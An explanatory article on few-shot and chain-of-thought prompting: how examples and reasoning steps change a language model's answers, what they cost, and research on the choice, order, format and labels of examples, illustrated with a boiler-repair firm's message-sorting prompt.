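# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting: how they work, what they cost and what they show about a model's capabilities

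## What a prompt can change in a trained model

Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting are techniques for getting better answers from a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both work by changing the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it begins its answer. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt states the task without any. A chain-of-thought prompt leads the model to write out reasoning steps before its final answer. Neither technique alters the model, and anyone who can write a prompt can use both. Researchers developed them between 2020 and 2022.

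### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. In a textbook example from *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) divide "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens, with "Lei" and "den" as separate tokens, one token for each of the other four words and one for the full stop. The list is often built by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that most often appears side by side, until the list reaches its planned size. The resulting tokens do not always match the units a task requires. When Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) tested models on addition in *Show Your Work*, they put spaces between the digits so that each digit would be a separate token.

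The model does one thing with these tokens. Given the sequence so far, it computes a probability for every token on the list as the next one. The software around it then picks a token, either the most probable (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of these single steps:

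$$P(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}; \theta)$$

The symbol θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. Rewriting the prompt changes *x* and leaves θ the same, but the probabilities on the left still change. Language models are unusual in that the input can hold the task as well as the data. With the same weights, a model will translate a sentence or add up a bill, depending on what the preceding text looks like.

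The formula also covers chain-of-thought prompting. Each token of the answer depends on the ones before it, so what the model writes early changes the probabilities of what it writes later. Few-shot prompting works through *x* alone, whereas chain-of-thought prompting uses *x* to get the model to write a longer *y*, with the reasoning before the result.

### Weights and context window

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made few-shot prompting widely known, has 175 billion weights, which stay the same for every user and every question once training ends. A model can also hold information in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 solved examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Windows have since become much larger, and Anthropic gives a figure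 of one million tokens for its model Claude Fable 5.1.

Text in the context window affects the model's answer but doesn't change its weights. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that if a user wants the model to draw on that text again, it has to be included in the next prompt. Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the software puts earlier parts of it back into the prompt. The software often also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the user never sees. A user's message is therefore only part of the prompt, and people who type the same message into different products are giving the models different prompts.

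Text in a prompt, such as a set of examples, can change how a model handles a task without changing its weights. This effect is usually called in-context learning, though the term caught on before anyone had established that the model learns something new from the prompt. Brown and colleagues said explicitly that their terms left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

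The older way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on the task. Brown and colleagues say this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. It also requires access to the weights and machines to train on. Prompting requires none of this, which makes it a user-side technique. A user can do it from a phone while the model runs in someone else's data centre. Outsiders can therefore use prompts to probe a model whose weights the developer keeps secret, though they can judge it only by the text it returns.

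### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A trained model runs in two stages, which *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) calls prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can process them in parallel, in a single pass through the model. In decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, with a full pass for each, because each new token depends on the one before. The system stores its intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them. As *AlignedServe* (2026) describes it, each new token is added to the end of the sequence and affects all the tokens after it.

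In one timing that Pope and colleagues published, writing a reply took far longer than reading the user's message. Their system ran PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on 64 chips. In 1.9 seconds, it read 64 new tokens from a user, consulted 1,920 stored tokens of earlier conversation and wrote a 64-token reply. At their rate of 29 milliseconds per written token, the reply took nearly all of that time, although the model read as many new tokens as it wrote. Hardware has changed since then, but *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) still describes models as reading tokens in parallel and writing them one at a time.

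Solved examples lengthen the model's input, while reasoning steps lengthen its output. The cost of each technique depends largely on this added length. Someone chooses the examples before the model processes the question, so they cannot contain anything worked out for that question. Reasoning steps can contain such work, and they become part of the model's input before it writes its final answer.

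### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The effect of a prompt also depends on which stages of training the model has completed. A base model has completed only the first and largest stage, in which it learns to predict text from a corpus that may run to trillions of tokens, so it continues whatever text it receives. Given a single exam question, it may write an answer or a second question, since exam questions often follow one another in text. Solved examples help a great deal because they set up a pattern whose obvious continuation is an answer in the right format. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a 2024 survey, treats in-context learning as a form of pattern completion.

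An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests paired with good responses, and usually on human judgements of which of two responses is better. It treats an exam question as a request, so a zero-shot prompt is often enough. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes an early case in which FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with 137 billion weights, beat the larger GPT-3 in over 80% of evaluations when neither was given examples. The two models came from different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tuning, but size cannot explain the result.

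A reasoning model has learned, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers, without being asked. In one common method, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks each final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Telling such a model to think step by step mostly asks for what it would do anyway. Users can instead adjust a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks. On Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic, thinking is always on, and a request to disable it returns an error.

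The boundary between the last two kinds depends partly on settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 thinks by default, but users can turn thinking off except at the highest effort levels. With thinking off, the same weights behave much more like an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so readers of a Claude Opus 5 score need to know which setting was used.

### One word problem, four ways of asking

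The difference between the techniques is easiest to see on a single question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more, which leaves it with 9. The paper's solved example is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, which gives him 11.

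| Way of asking | What the prompt contains | What it leads the model to write |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The apple question | A direct answer: a number, with no steps before it |
| Few-shot | The tennis-ball question with the bare answer 11, then the apple question | A direct answer in the same format |
| Zero-shot with a request for steps | The apple question, then "Let's think step by step" | Reasoning steps, then a number |
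| Few-shot with written steps | The tennis-ball question with its working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), then the apple question | Steps modelled on the example, then a number |

The table is simplified. A prompt with one example is strictly "one-shot", and Wei and colleagues used eight examples for most of their tests. In their illustration, the model answered 27 when the example gave only the result, and 9 when the example showed its working. They picked that case to make a point, so it doesn't show how often the working helps. The two prompts differed little, though. Neither contained any information about apples, and the tennis-ball working does not even include a subtraction.

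The third row comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They placed "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin. The model then had to continue from those words, and a plausible continuation is a first step.

### From GPT-3 to models that reason unasked

Researchers tried few-shot prompting in 2019 on a much smaller model than GPT-3, and it scored 4% on one set of questions. GPT-3, in May 2020, was the first to match or beat fine-tuned models on some tasks with only examples in its prompt. In late 2021 Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results into a scratchpad, mostly by fine-tuning them. The scratchpad also worked from a prompt with four examples, where it raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, and in May Kojima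 and colleagues got much of the benefit from one sentence and no examples. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The programmer Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes it as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. OpenAI has since retired that early version, and the leading models of late 2026 reason without being asked. Anthropic lets the model decide, for each request, whether to think and for how long, according to the company's *Steering thinking*.

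Most of the evidence on these techniques comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K tests grade-school arithmetic with word problems that take several steps. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond, also multiple-choice, tests expert-level physics, biology and chemistry.

On GSM8K, Kojima and colleagues tested all four prompting methods on one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. Its score rose from 10.4% with a plain zero-shot prompt to 48.7% with eight worked examples. The weights and questions stayed the same, and greedy decoding ruled out sampling luck. Such a large difference doesn't always involve reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same model scored 12.7% when the prompt ended with a phrase fitted to the answer format and 54.3% when it ended with "The answer is". Random guessing would get about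 half of these questions right, so the lower score probably reflects answers that the scoring could not use more than it reflects ignorance. Both scores are accurate results for the same model, which leaves open what such a score measures.

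## Writing a prompt with examples

Whoever writes a few-shot prompt has to decide whether it needs examples at all, then how many, which ones, with what balance of labels, in what order and in what format. Every one of these choices can move the score. Take a firm that repairs boilers and wants a model to sort its customers' messages by urgency, so that staff see the dangerous ones first. Its first prompt could be zero-shot:

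```
Sort the customer's message into one of three groups.
Urgent: someone may be in danger, or a home with a baby
  or an ill person has no heating.
Soon: something has broken, but nobody is in danger.
Routine: everything else, including complaints and bills.
Answer with one word.

Message: There's been a faint smell of gas since your engineer left.
Group:
```

Some of this is common sense and some is the firm's own rules. Most people would call a broken boiler in January urgent, but this firm does so only if a baby or an ill person lives there. It labels a furious complaint about an invoice Routine and a calm mention of gas Urgent.

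### Whether to use examples

The case for examples began with GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues tested on more than two dozen datasets with only an instruction, with one example and with many. They usually drew the examples at random from each task's training questions. Where a dataset allowed it, they tried several numbers of examples on separate practice questions and used the best number in the final test. The table gives some of their results as percentages correct, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

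| Task | Zero-shot | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a text) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

WebQuestions and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, and a few random examples are very unlikely to supply the facts needed for the next question. Yet adding examples nearly tripled the score on WebQuestions and raised it by only a tenth on TriviaQA. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to the model. In translation from Romanian, one example raised the score almost as much as 64 did.

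Examples can show a model what the task is, as in LAMBADA, where it must predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that only one word is missing, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. GPT-3 scored ten points higher with several examples in that form than with none, but almost four points lower with only one. They suspect that the model needed several examples to recognise the pattern. However, their zero-shot prompt used a different format, so the blanks may also have contributed to the drop.

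Examples often help stronger models less. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on logic puzzles, first without examples and then with eight that included written reasoning. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the score of Google's Gemma 4 model with 4 billion weights rose from 65.5% to 85.2%, while the version with 31 billion went from 90.2% to 91.5%. On hard puzzles, the larger Gemma fell from 87.3% to 85.9%, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion weights gained five points. Differences of a point or two, averaged over five runs, may be noise.

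OpenAI advises users to start zero-shot, add examples if that fails and fine-tune only if both fail. The boiler firm can test a zero-shot prompt with little work by running it on a hundred old messages that staff have already sorted and reading the mistakes. If the model files angry complaints under Urgent, the firm could add an example that shows the correct category. If there are no mistakes, examples would only make the prompt longer.

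### How many examples

Brown and colleagues found that more examples were usually, but not always, better. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports that when GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, its average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The model often just repeated the example's topic. Even with 16 examples, accuracy depended heavily on which ones the prompt contained.

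GPT-3's small context window limited how many examples a prompt could hold, and longer windows later let researchers test many more. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds and sometimes thousands of examples, and on many tasks its scores kept rising well beyond the few-shot range. Few people can write hundreds of worked solutions, so the team also had a model write them and kept the ones that reached the right answer.

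Later results are less uniform. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, had seven models sort software requirements into functional ones (what a program must do) and non-functional ones (such as how fast or secure it must be). They raised the number of examples in steps from 0 to 160. On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the seven, got worse from the start. In a test on the other dataset, given more than 20 examples, it either called every requirement functional or guessed.

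The number of examples may not be the only cause of the decline. Tang and colleagues added the examples most similar to the question first, so the examples in a prompt with 160 were less relevant on average than those in a prompt with 10. The number of labels matters too. They cite earlier work in which models with long context windows kept improving with hundreds of examples when there were many possible labels. If the boiler firm wanted to match messages to sixty spare-part codes, half a dozen examples would leave most codes without one.

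Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises users to experiment with the number of examples and warns that with too many, the model may overfit, meaning it copies features of the examples that are irrelevant to the task. The boiler firm has only three labels, so it can start with six examples and add more only if the model makes mistakes that more examples could fix.

### Which examples

The simplest way to choose examples is at random. A more elaborate method uses software to pick new examples for each question. Liu, Shen and colleagues did this in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021). They turned each stored example and each new question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and put the examples closest to the question in the prompt. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored about 45% higher than with random examples.

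Choosing examples by shared words can work better than choosing them by similar meaning. Tang and colleagues compared random selection and embeddings with TF-IDF, an older method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. TF-IDF produced the best result for almost every model. Their task may have favoured it, since requirements documents reuse a fixed technical vocabulary.

Even a carefully retrieved set of examples can be improved. In *You Only Edit Once*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from examples picked by Liu and colleagues' method and allowed one change, either deleting an example or swapping it for another. On a task that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, the best possible change for each question raised accuracy by 16.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 26.0 points in Llama 3 8B. These figures are upper limits, because finding the best change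 required knowing the right answer, and with many changes to try, some will turn a wrong answer into a right one by luck.

Wen and colleagues therefore trained a small model to choose the change without seeing the answer, and its choices gained 7.4 and 8.2 points on the same task. With one example in the prompt, its choices raised average accuracy across three classification tasks and four models from 81.2% to 88.1%. Random changes gained almost nothing on average, so the benefit came from choosing well. The models answering the questions in this comparison had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and larger ones may depend less on the choice.

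Picking examples for each message requires a store of labelled messages and a search every time, and it loses some of the discount that providers offer on repeated text. For three labels, a fixed set is a reasonable start. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples that closely resemble the real use, cover edge cases and vary enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns. The boiler firm uses three plain messages and three that the zero-shot prompt got wrong.

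### The balance of labels

Zhao and colleagues traced much of GPT-3's instability to a few simple biases. They tested a version with 2.7 billion weights on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. When most of the examples in the prompt were positive, the model answered "Positive" far too often. When a task had no list of labels, the model also tended to repeat answers from the examples. In a test of factual recall with four examples, it did so 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.

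The wording of the labels also affected GPT-3's answers, because the model was more likely to output words that are common in its training text. When it sorted the encyclopedia entries without examples, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the dataset contained equal numbers of each.

If nine in ten messages to the boiler firm are Routine, a representative sample of ten would contain only one example with a different label. If this biased the model towards Routine, it would mislabel some of the messages that matter most. Tang and colleagues dealt with uneven datasets by taking one example of each label in turn. The firm can do the same, using two examples of each label.

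Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The user keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the real question with text that has no content, such as "N/A". Ideally the model would then give every label the same probability. Whatever it gives instead is an estimate of its bias under that particular prompt. If *cᵢ* is the probability of label *i* for the empty question and *pᵢ* its probability for a real one, the corrected answer is the label with the highest ratio:

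$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{p_i}{c_i}$$

With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and a 38.2% probability of being negative. The correction divides a review's probabilities by these figures. Suppose a review gets 58% for positive and 42% for negative, so it would count as positive without the correction. The corrected scores are 0.58/0.618, or about 0.94, for positive and 0.42/0.382, or about 1.10, for negative, so the review counts as negative. The method improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Gains this large were possible because the model's probabilities often separated positive and negative reviews well, and only the threshold between them was wrong. For one prompt, moving the threshold from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy.

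Later researchers looked for better estimates of the bias. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a method that replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts. It also covers batch calibration, whose inventors found that the earlier estimates could be inaccurate when a question has several sentences.

In the boiler prompt, the firm's rules put empty messages in Routine, so a model that answers "Routine" to "N/A" is right, and a correction would make it worse. The method also needs the model's probabilities, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists the setting that returns them as unsupported. Without them, users can still balance the examples and then count how often the model gives each label to messages that staff have already sorted.

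### The order of examples

Changing the order of the examples can greatly change the score. Zhao and colleagues took ten sets of four SST-2 examples and ran GPT-3 on every possible order of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, where guessing would get about 50%, to 93.4%. One cause is a bias towards answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples followed by one negative, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

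Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that the order of examples affected models of every size they tried, including the largest of the time. The effect didn't depend on a particular set of examples, and an order that suited one model did not carry over to another. Because the main attraction of few-shot prompting is that it needs so little labelled data, they tested candidate orders on questions the model had generated itself. They then picked the orders with the highest entropy, meaning those whose answers were spread most evenly over the labels, because a poor order often leads a model to give the same answer to almost everything.

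Newer work confirms that the order of examples matters, but does not confirm that the end of the prompt always matters most. *Order Matters* (2025) compares the effects of reordering examples and choosing different ones, and concludes that order is significant and that an order that works everywhere is hard to find. Qiu and colleagues replaced 28 of the 32 examples in a prompt with misleading ones and varied their position. Llama 2 7B did worst when the misleading examples came last, next to the question, scoring 58.1% compared with 72.9% when they were placed at random. Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first, scoring 85.2% compared with 92.8% when they came last.

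Six examples can be arranged in 720 orders, so the boiler firm doesn't try them all. It chooses an order in which no label appears twice in a row and an Urgent example comes last. If the model favours the final label, the likely result is a needless phone call, which is better than a missed gas leak. The firm then tries two or three other orders on its old messages. If many answers change, the prompt is fragile, even if it scores well.

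OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* usually puts examples after the instructions, with background material that changes between requests near the end. Anthropic advises putting long documents at the top, above the instructions and examples. The customer's message in the boiler prompt is short, so it comes last.

### The format of examples

Zhao and colleagues also changed only the layout, keeping the same examples in the same order. They wrote 14 more formats for SST-2, including questions and answers, conversations and imitation web pages. Some formats gave higher average accuracy than others, but in every format they plotted, accuracy still varied widely with the choice of examples.

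Formatting can affect a model's performance even when it doesn't change the prompt's meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied features such as separators, spacing and capital letters. The largest gap they found between the best and worst formats was 76 points, on Llama 2 13B. Gaps that large were not typical, but larger models, additional examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem.

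Google advises users to give all examples the same structure, down to the spaces and line breaks. Anthropic suggests enclosing them in tags, so that the model can tell them apart from the instructions. In a prompt as short as the boiler firm's, repeated field names and blank lines do the same job. The instructions stay as they were, and the rest now looks like this:

```
Message: THIRD time I've asked for a corrected invoice. Useless.
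Group: Routine

Message: Radiators are cold upstairs but fine downstairs.
Group: Soon

Message: Hi, no rush, but the carbon monoxide alarm keeps going off.
Group: Urgent

Message: Boiler is dead and I have guests tonight. SORT IT OUT.
Group: Soon

Message: Could I move my yearly service to May?
Group: Routine

Message: No heating since last night, my mother is on oxygen and
  NOBODY picks up your phone!
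Group: Urgent

Message: There's been a faint smell of gas since your engineer left.
Group:
```

If other software will process the answer, developers now have more reliable ways than examples to control its format. For classification, Anthropic recommends giving the model a closed list of permitted labels or using structured outputs, a feature that restricts the reply to a set pattern. The company also says its newer models reliably follow complicated formats when told to. These methods do part of what examples did for GPT-3. These constraints ensure that the answer is one of the three labels, but it can still be wrong.

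### When correct examples lower accuracy

Examples can lower a model's accuracy even when their labels are correct. Qiu and colleagues altered the examples in a prompt while keeping every one correct. In the film reviews, they changed sentences like "I can say this film is wonderful", labelled positive, to "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative. When they altered all 32 examples, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. It hardly changed for the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models.

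The models had not simply lost track of the task, since each example came with an instruction to judge sentiment, and replacing reviews with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, hurt performance only mildly. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model also infers from the examples what kind of text to expect and which features decide the answer. After many negated sentences, it may treat the wording of a negation as decisive and misjudge a plain review that looks similar.

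The effect was smaller on the logic puzzles, where irrelevant facts were added to the examples and the premises were shuffled. On the hard puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 57.8% to 51.9% and the larger Gemma 4 from 85.9% to 84.6%. The danger therefore seems greatest for people who run small models, often to save money or to keep data on their own machines.

These results limit how far to follow the advice to cover edge cases. In three of the boiler firm's six examples, the customer's tone is misleading, with anger about something minor or calm about something dangerous. If all six were like that, a small model might take anger as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong. The last example is therefore an angry message labelled Urgent, and two of the others are ordinary.

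### Worked reasoning shown to reasoning models

An example can also contain a full solution, which helped earlier models a great deal. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether such examples help reasoning models. They gave five reasoning models the problems from GPQA Diamond and from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. For each problem, a search retrieved the most similar examples from a collection of 114,000 problems solved by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model.

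Accuracy fell in all five models on both tests. With one example, it dropped by roughly 6–16% on AIME and 1–5% on GPQA. With three, it dropped by up to 35% on AIME and 4–8% on GPQA. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the models had been trained on R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their drop in accuracy.

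One of the two causes Wang and colleagues identify is copying. If a solved problem looks similar to the new one, the model may treat them as the same and reuse steps or even the answer. In their illustration, both problems involve the digits 1 to 8, and the model reuses the idea of two groups that each add up to 18. But this idea is also correct for the new problem, because an eight-digit number that uses each of those digits once is divisible by 11 only if each set of alternate digits adds up to 18, so the illustration is weaker evidence than the scores.

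The other cause is that the model does not use the method that would have helped. In one of the AIME problems, the task is to find ways to fill chairs in a row so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The solved example listed forbidden pairs, and listing forbidden groups of three would have worked here. The model applied a stricter rule, that no two people could sit side by side.

Their first fix was to let the model reason with the examples in view, then remove them and have it answer from the question and its own reasoning. This recovered part of the loss but still did worse than using no examples. Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, has three steps. The model first compares the solved problem with the new one. It then uses the comparison and the old solution to write down which methods carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem using only these notes as a guide. A longer version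 adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning.

On a 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's solutions, accuracy on AIME rose from 42.0% without examples to 48.0% with the three-step method and 51.3% with the longer version. On GPQA it rose from 51.3% to 53.3% and 55.2%. Both versions use more computation than a single attempt, though, and extra computation can also help without examples. The same model scored 52.0% on AIME when it made 32 separate attempts at each question and its most common answer was counted. Voting in this way beat the longer version on AIME in all three models that Wang and colleagues compared, but the longer version won on GPQA in two of the three. Good notes from a solved problem may help a little, but much of the gain could come from the extra computation.

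### What developers advise and what examples still do well

Model developers disagree about how to use examples. Google recommends including them in every prompt and says that clear ones can replace the instructions. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says that examples should always come with clear instructions, since a model may otherwise pick up an unintended pattern. For reasoning models, OpenAI advises trying a prompt without examples first, as Willison quotes it. DeepSeek left examples out when it evaluated R1, according to Wang and colleagues.

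Google's advice to always include examples seems to conflict with the measurements. Examples slightly lowered the scores of two recent models on the hard logic puzzles, and worked solutions lowered the scores of every reasoning model that Wang and colleagues tested. Those models were much smaller than today's leading ones, so the losses may differ in size for leading models, but trying the prompt without examples takes little effort. The boiler rules also support Google Cloud's position over the idea of dropping instructions, because a model couldn't learn from any six messages that the exception covers babies and ill people but not, say, guests.

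Anthropic says that worked examples influence how its models think, and recommends presenting each as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. This format is closer to the notes in Insight-to-Solve than to the long solutions that hurt performance, so the two positions may conflict less than they seem to.

Most of the developers' advice is about uses other than hard reasoning. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. In a demonstration by Google, a model chooses the better of two explanations of how snow forms. Without examples, it picks the longer one. After two examples in which the shorter explanation wins, it picks the shorter one, although the prompt never mentions length. The shorter explanation comes second in one example and first in the other, so the model can't be choosing by position. This is one demonstration by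 a vendor and not a measurement, but it shows that examples can convey a preference the writer hasn't put into words.

The sample prompts in OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 contain instructions but no worked examples. For visual design, however, the guide suggests giving the model a reference image, because some details are hard to describe in words. Tone is also hard to describe. If the boiler firm wanted the model to draft replies as well, three good letters from its files would probably convey the house style better than the instruction "friendly but professional".

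Examples are also useful for showing a model a firm's own definitions, which it can't work out from general ability alone. This firm doesn't treat every dead boiler in winter as urgent. A stronger model may guess that it does, since that would be right by ordinary standards. The message about the guests shows the model how to apply the firm's definition.

When examples go wrong, the answers usually show it:

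| Failure | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One label has too many examples | That label comes back much more often than staff would use it | Use the same number for each label |
| The order sways the answers | The same examples in another order give different answers | Mix the labels and test several orders |
| The model copies an example | Answers repeat its label, wording or details | Add varied examples, or remove that one |
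| The prompt has too many examples | The score peaks and then falls as the number grows | Go back to the peak and keep the most relevant |
| Tricky cases dominate | The model now gets plain messages wrong that it got right zero-shot | Replace some tricky cases with ordinary ones |
| The examples share an accidental feature | Answers follow length or tone instead of the rule | Vary the feature and state the rule |
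| The layout is inconsistent | Answers contain extra words or altered labels | Give all examples one layout, or restrict the output |
| Worked solutions mislead a reasoning model | Steps from the example turn up where they don't fit, and zero-shot scores higher | Remove the solutions, or describe the method briefly |

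## How examples change the model's answers

The boiler firm's six examples could help a model in two ways. They could show it that the task is to sort messages by urgency, which it can already do because its training text contained plenty of emergencies and complaints. Or they could give it a rule it could not have learned in training, such as this firm's narrow definition of Urgent. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls the first task recognition and the second task learning, because the model picks up a new link between inputs and labels.

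Recognition needs only the texts and the label names, so it should survive if someone mixes up which label goes with which text. Learning depends on the pairings. Researchers have therefore tampered with the labels in the examples and measured what happens to accuracy. With film reviews, the treatments look like this:

| Labels in the examples | Label for "A wonderful film" | What the model can still use |
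|---|---|---|
| Correct | Positive | Everything |
| Random | Positive or Negative, by chance | The kind of text, the label names and the layout |
| Reversed | Negative | The same cues, but the pairings contradict them |
| Meaningless | Foo | The pairings, with no help from the label names |

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested six models, the smallest with 774 million weights and the largest GPT-3, and normally put 16 examples in each prompt. They scored each model both by taking the most probable label for the text and by taking the label that made the text most probable. Replacing correct labels with random ones usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most models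 still scored clearly higher with randomly labelled examples than with none.

They then changed other parts of the examples. Replacing the texts with random, unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they compared. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring. When they broke up the pairs and left only a list of texts or a list of labels, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. One model with extra training on few-shot prompts kept 95% of the gain in classification when the examples paired random sentences with random labels from the right set, which left almost nothing except the layout and the names of the permitted answers.

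Min and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. Other researchers soon disputed this. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* mostly reports averages, and *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) shows that these conceal large differences between datasets. On a hate-speech dataset, the open model GPT-J scored up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Across 17 classification datasets with direct scoring, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage-point drop in the share of correct labels. Random labels in a two-label task are right half the time, so at that rate they would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The datasets where wrong labels did little harm were mostly ones where the model was close to guessing even with correct labels, so its accuracy had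 little room to fall.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that models gave to answers and tried every number of examples that would fit in the context window. With random labels, Llama 2 70B gave the right answers a lower probability on all nine tasks. The drop grew as they added examples, so a test with 16 examples understates it. Accuracy often changed much less than the probabilities did, which is another reason the earlier test found so little effect.

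They also built a task that couldn't have been in any model's training data. Two of the paper's authors took their private messages to each other and had models identify who wrote each one. Every model they tried except one small Falcon model did better than chance. Training may teach a model that people differ in style, but it can't have taught these two people's styles, so the models must have learned them from the examples. This is the clearest evidence that task learning happens.

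### Reversed and meaningless labels

Reversing the labels in a prompt's examples tests whether a model follows the examples or the word associations it learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels but scored the answers against the true ones. When every label is reversed, a model that ignores the reversal keeps its usual accuracy, and one that follows it perfectly scores 100% minus that accuracy. With 16 examples per label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels reversed to 22.5% with all of them reversed. Small models hardly changed. The largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance, so the examples cancelled its existing associations without replacing them.

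When Jerry Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored at chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion. After instruction tuning, the smallest PaLM model did 9.6% better on meaningless labels. The tuned models never fell below chance on fully reversed labels, while an untuned PaLM fell to 31%. Tuning apparently made the models better at learning new labels but also more reliant on the usual meanings of familiar words. That may not hold for every kind of tuning, since text-davinci-002 is also a tuned model.

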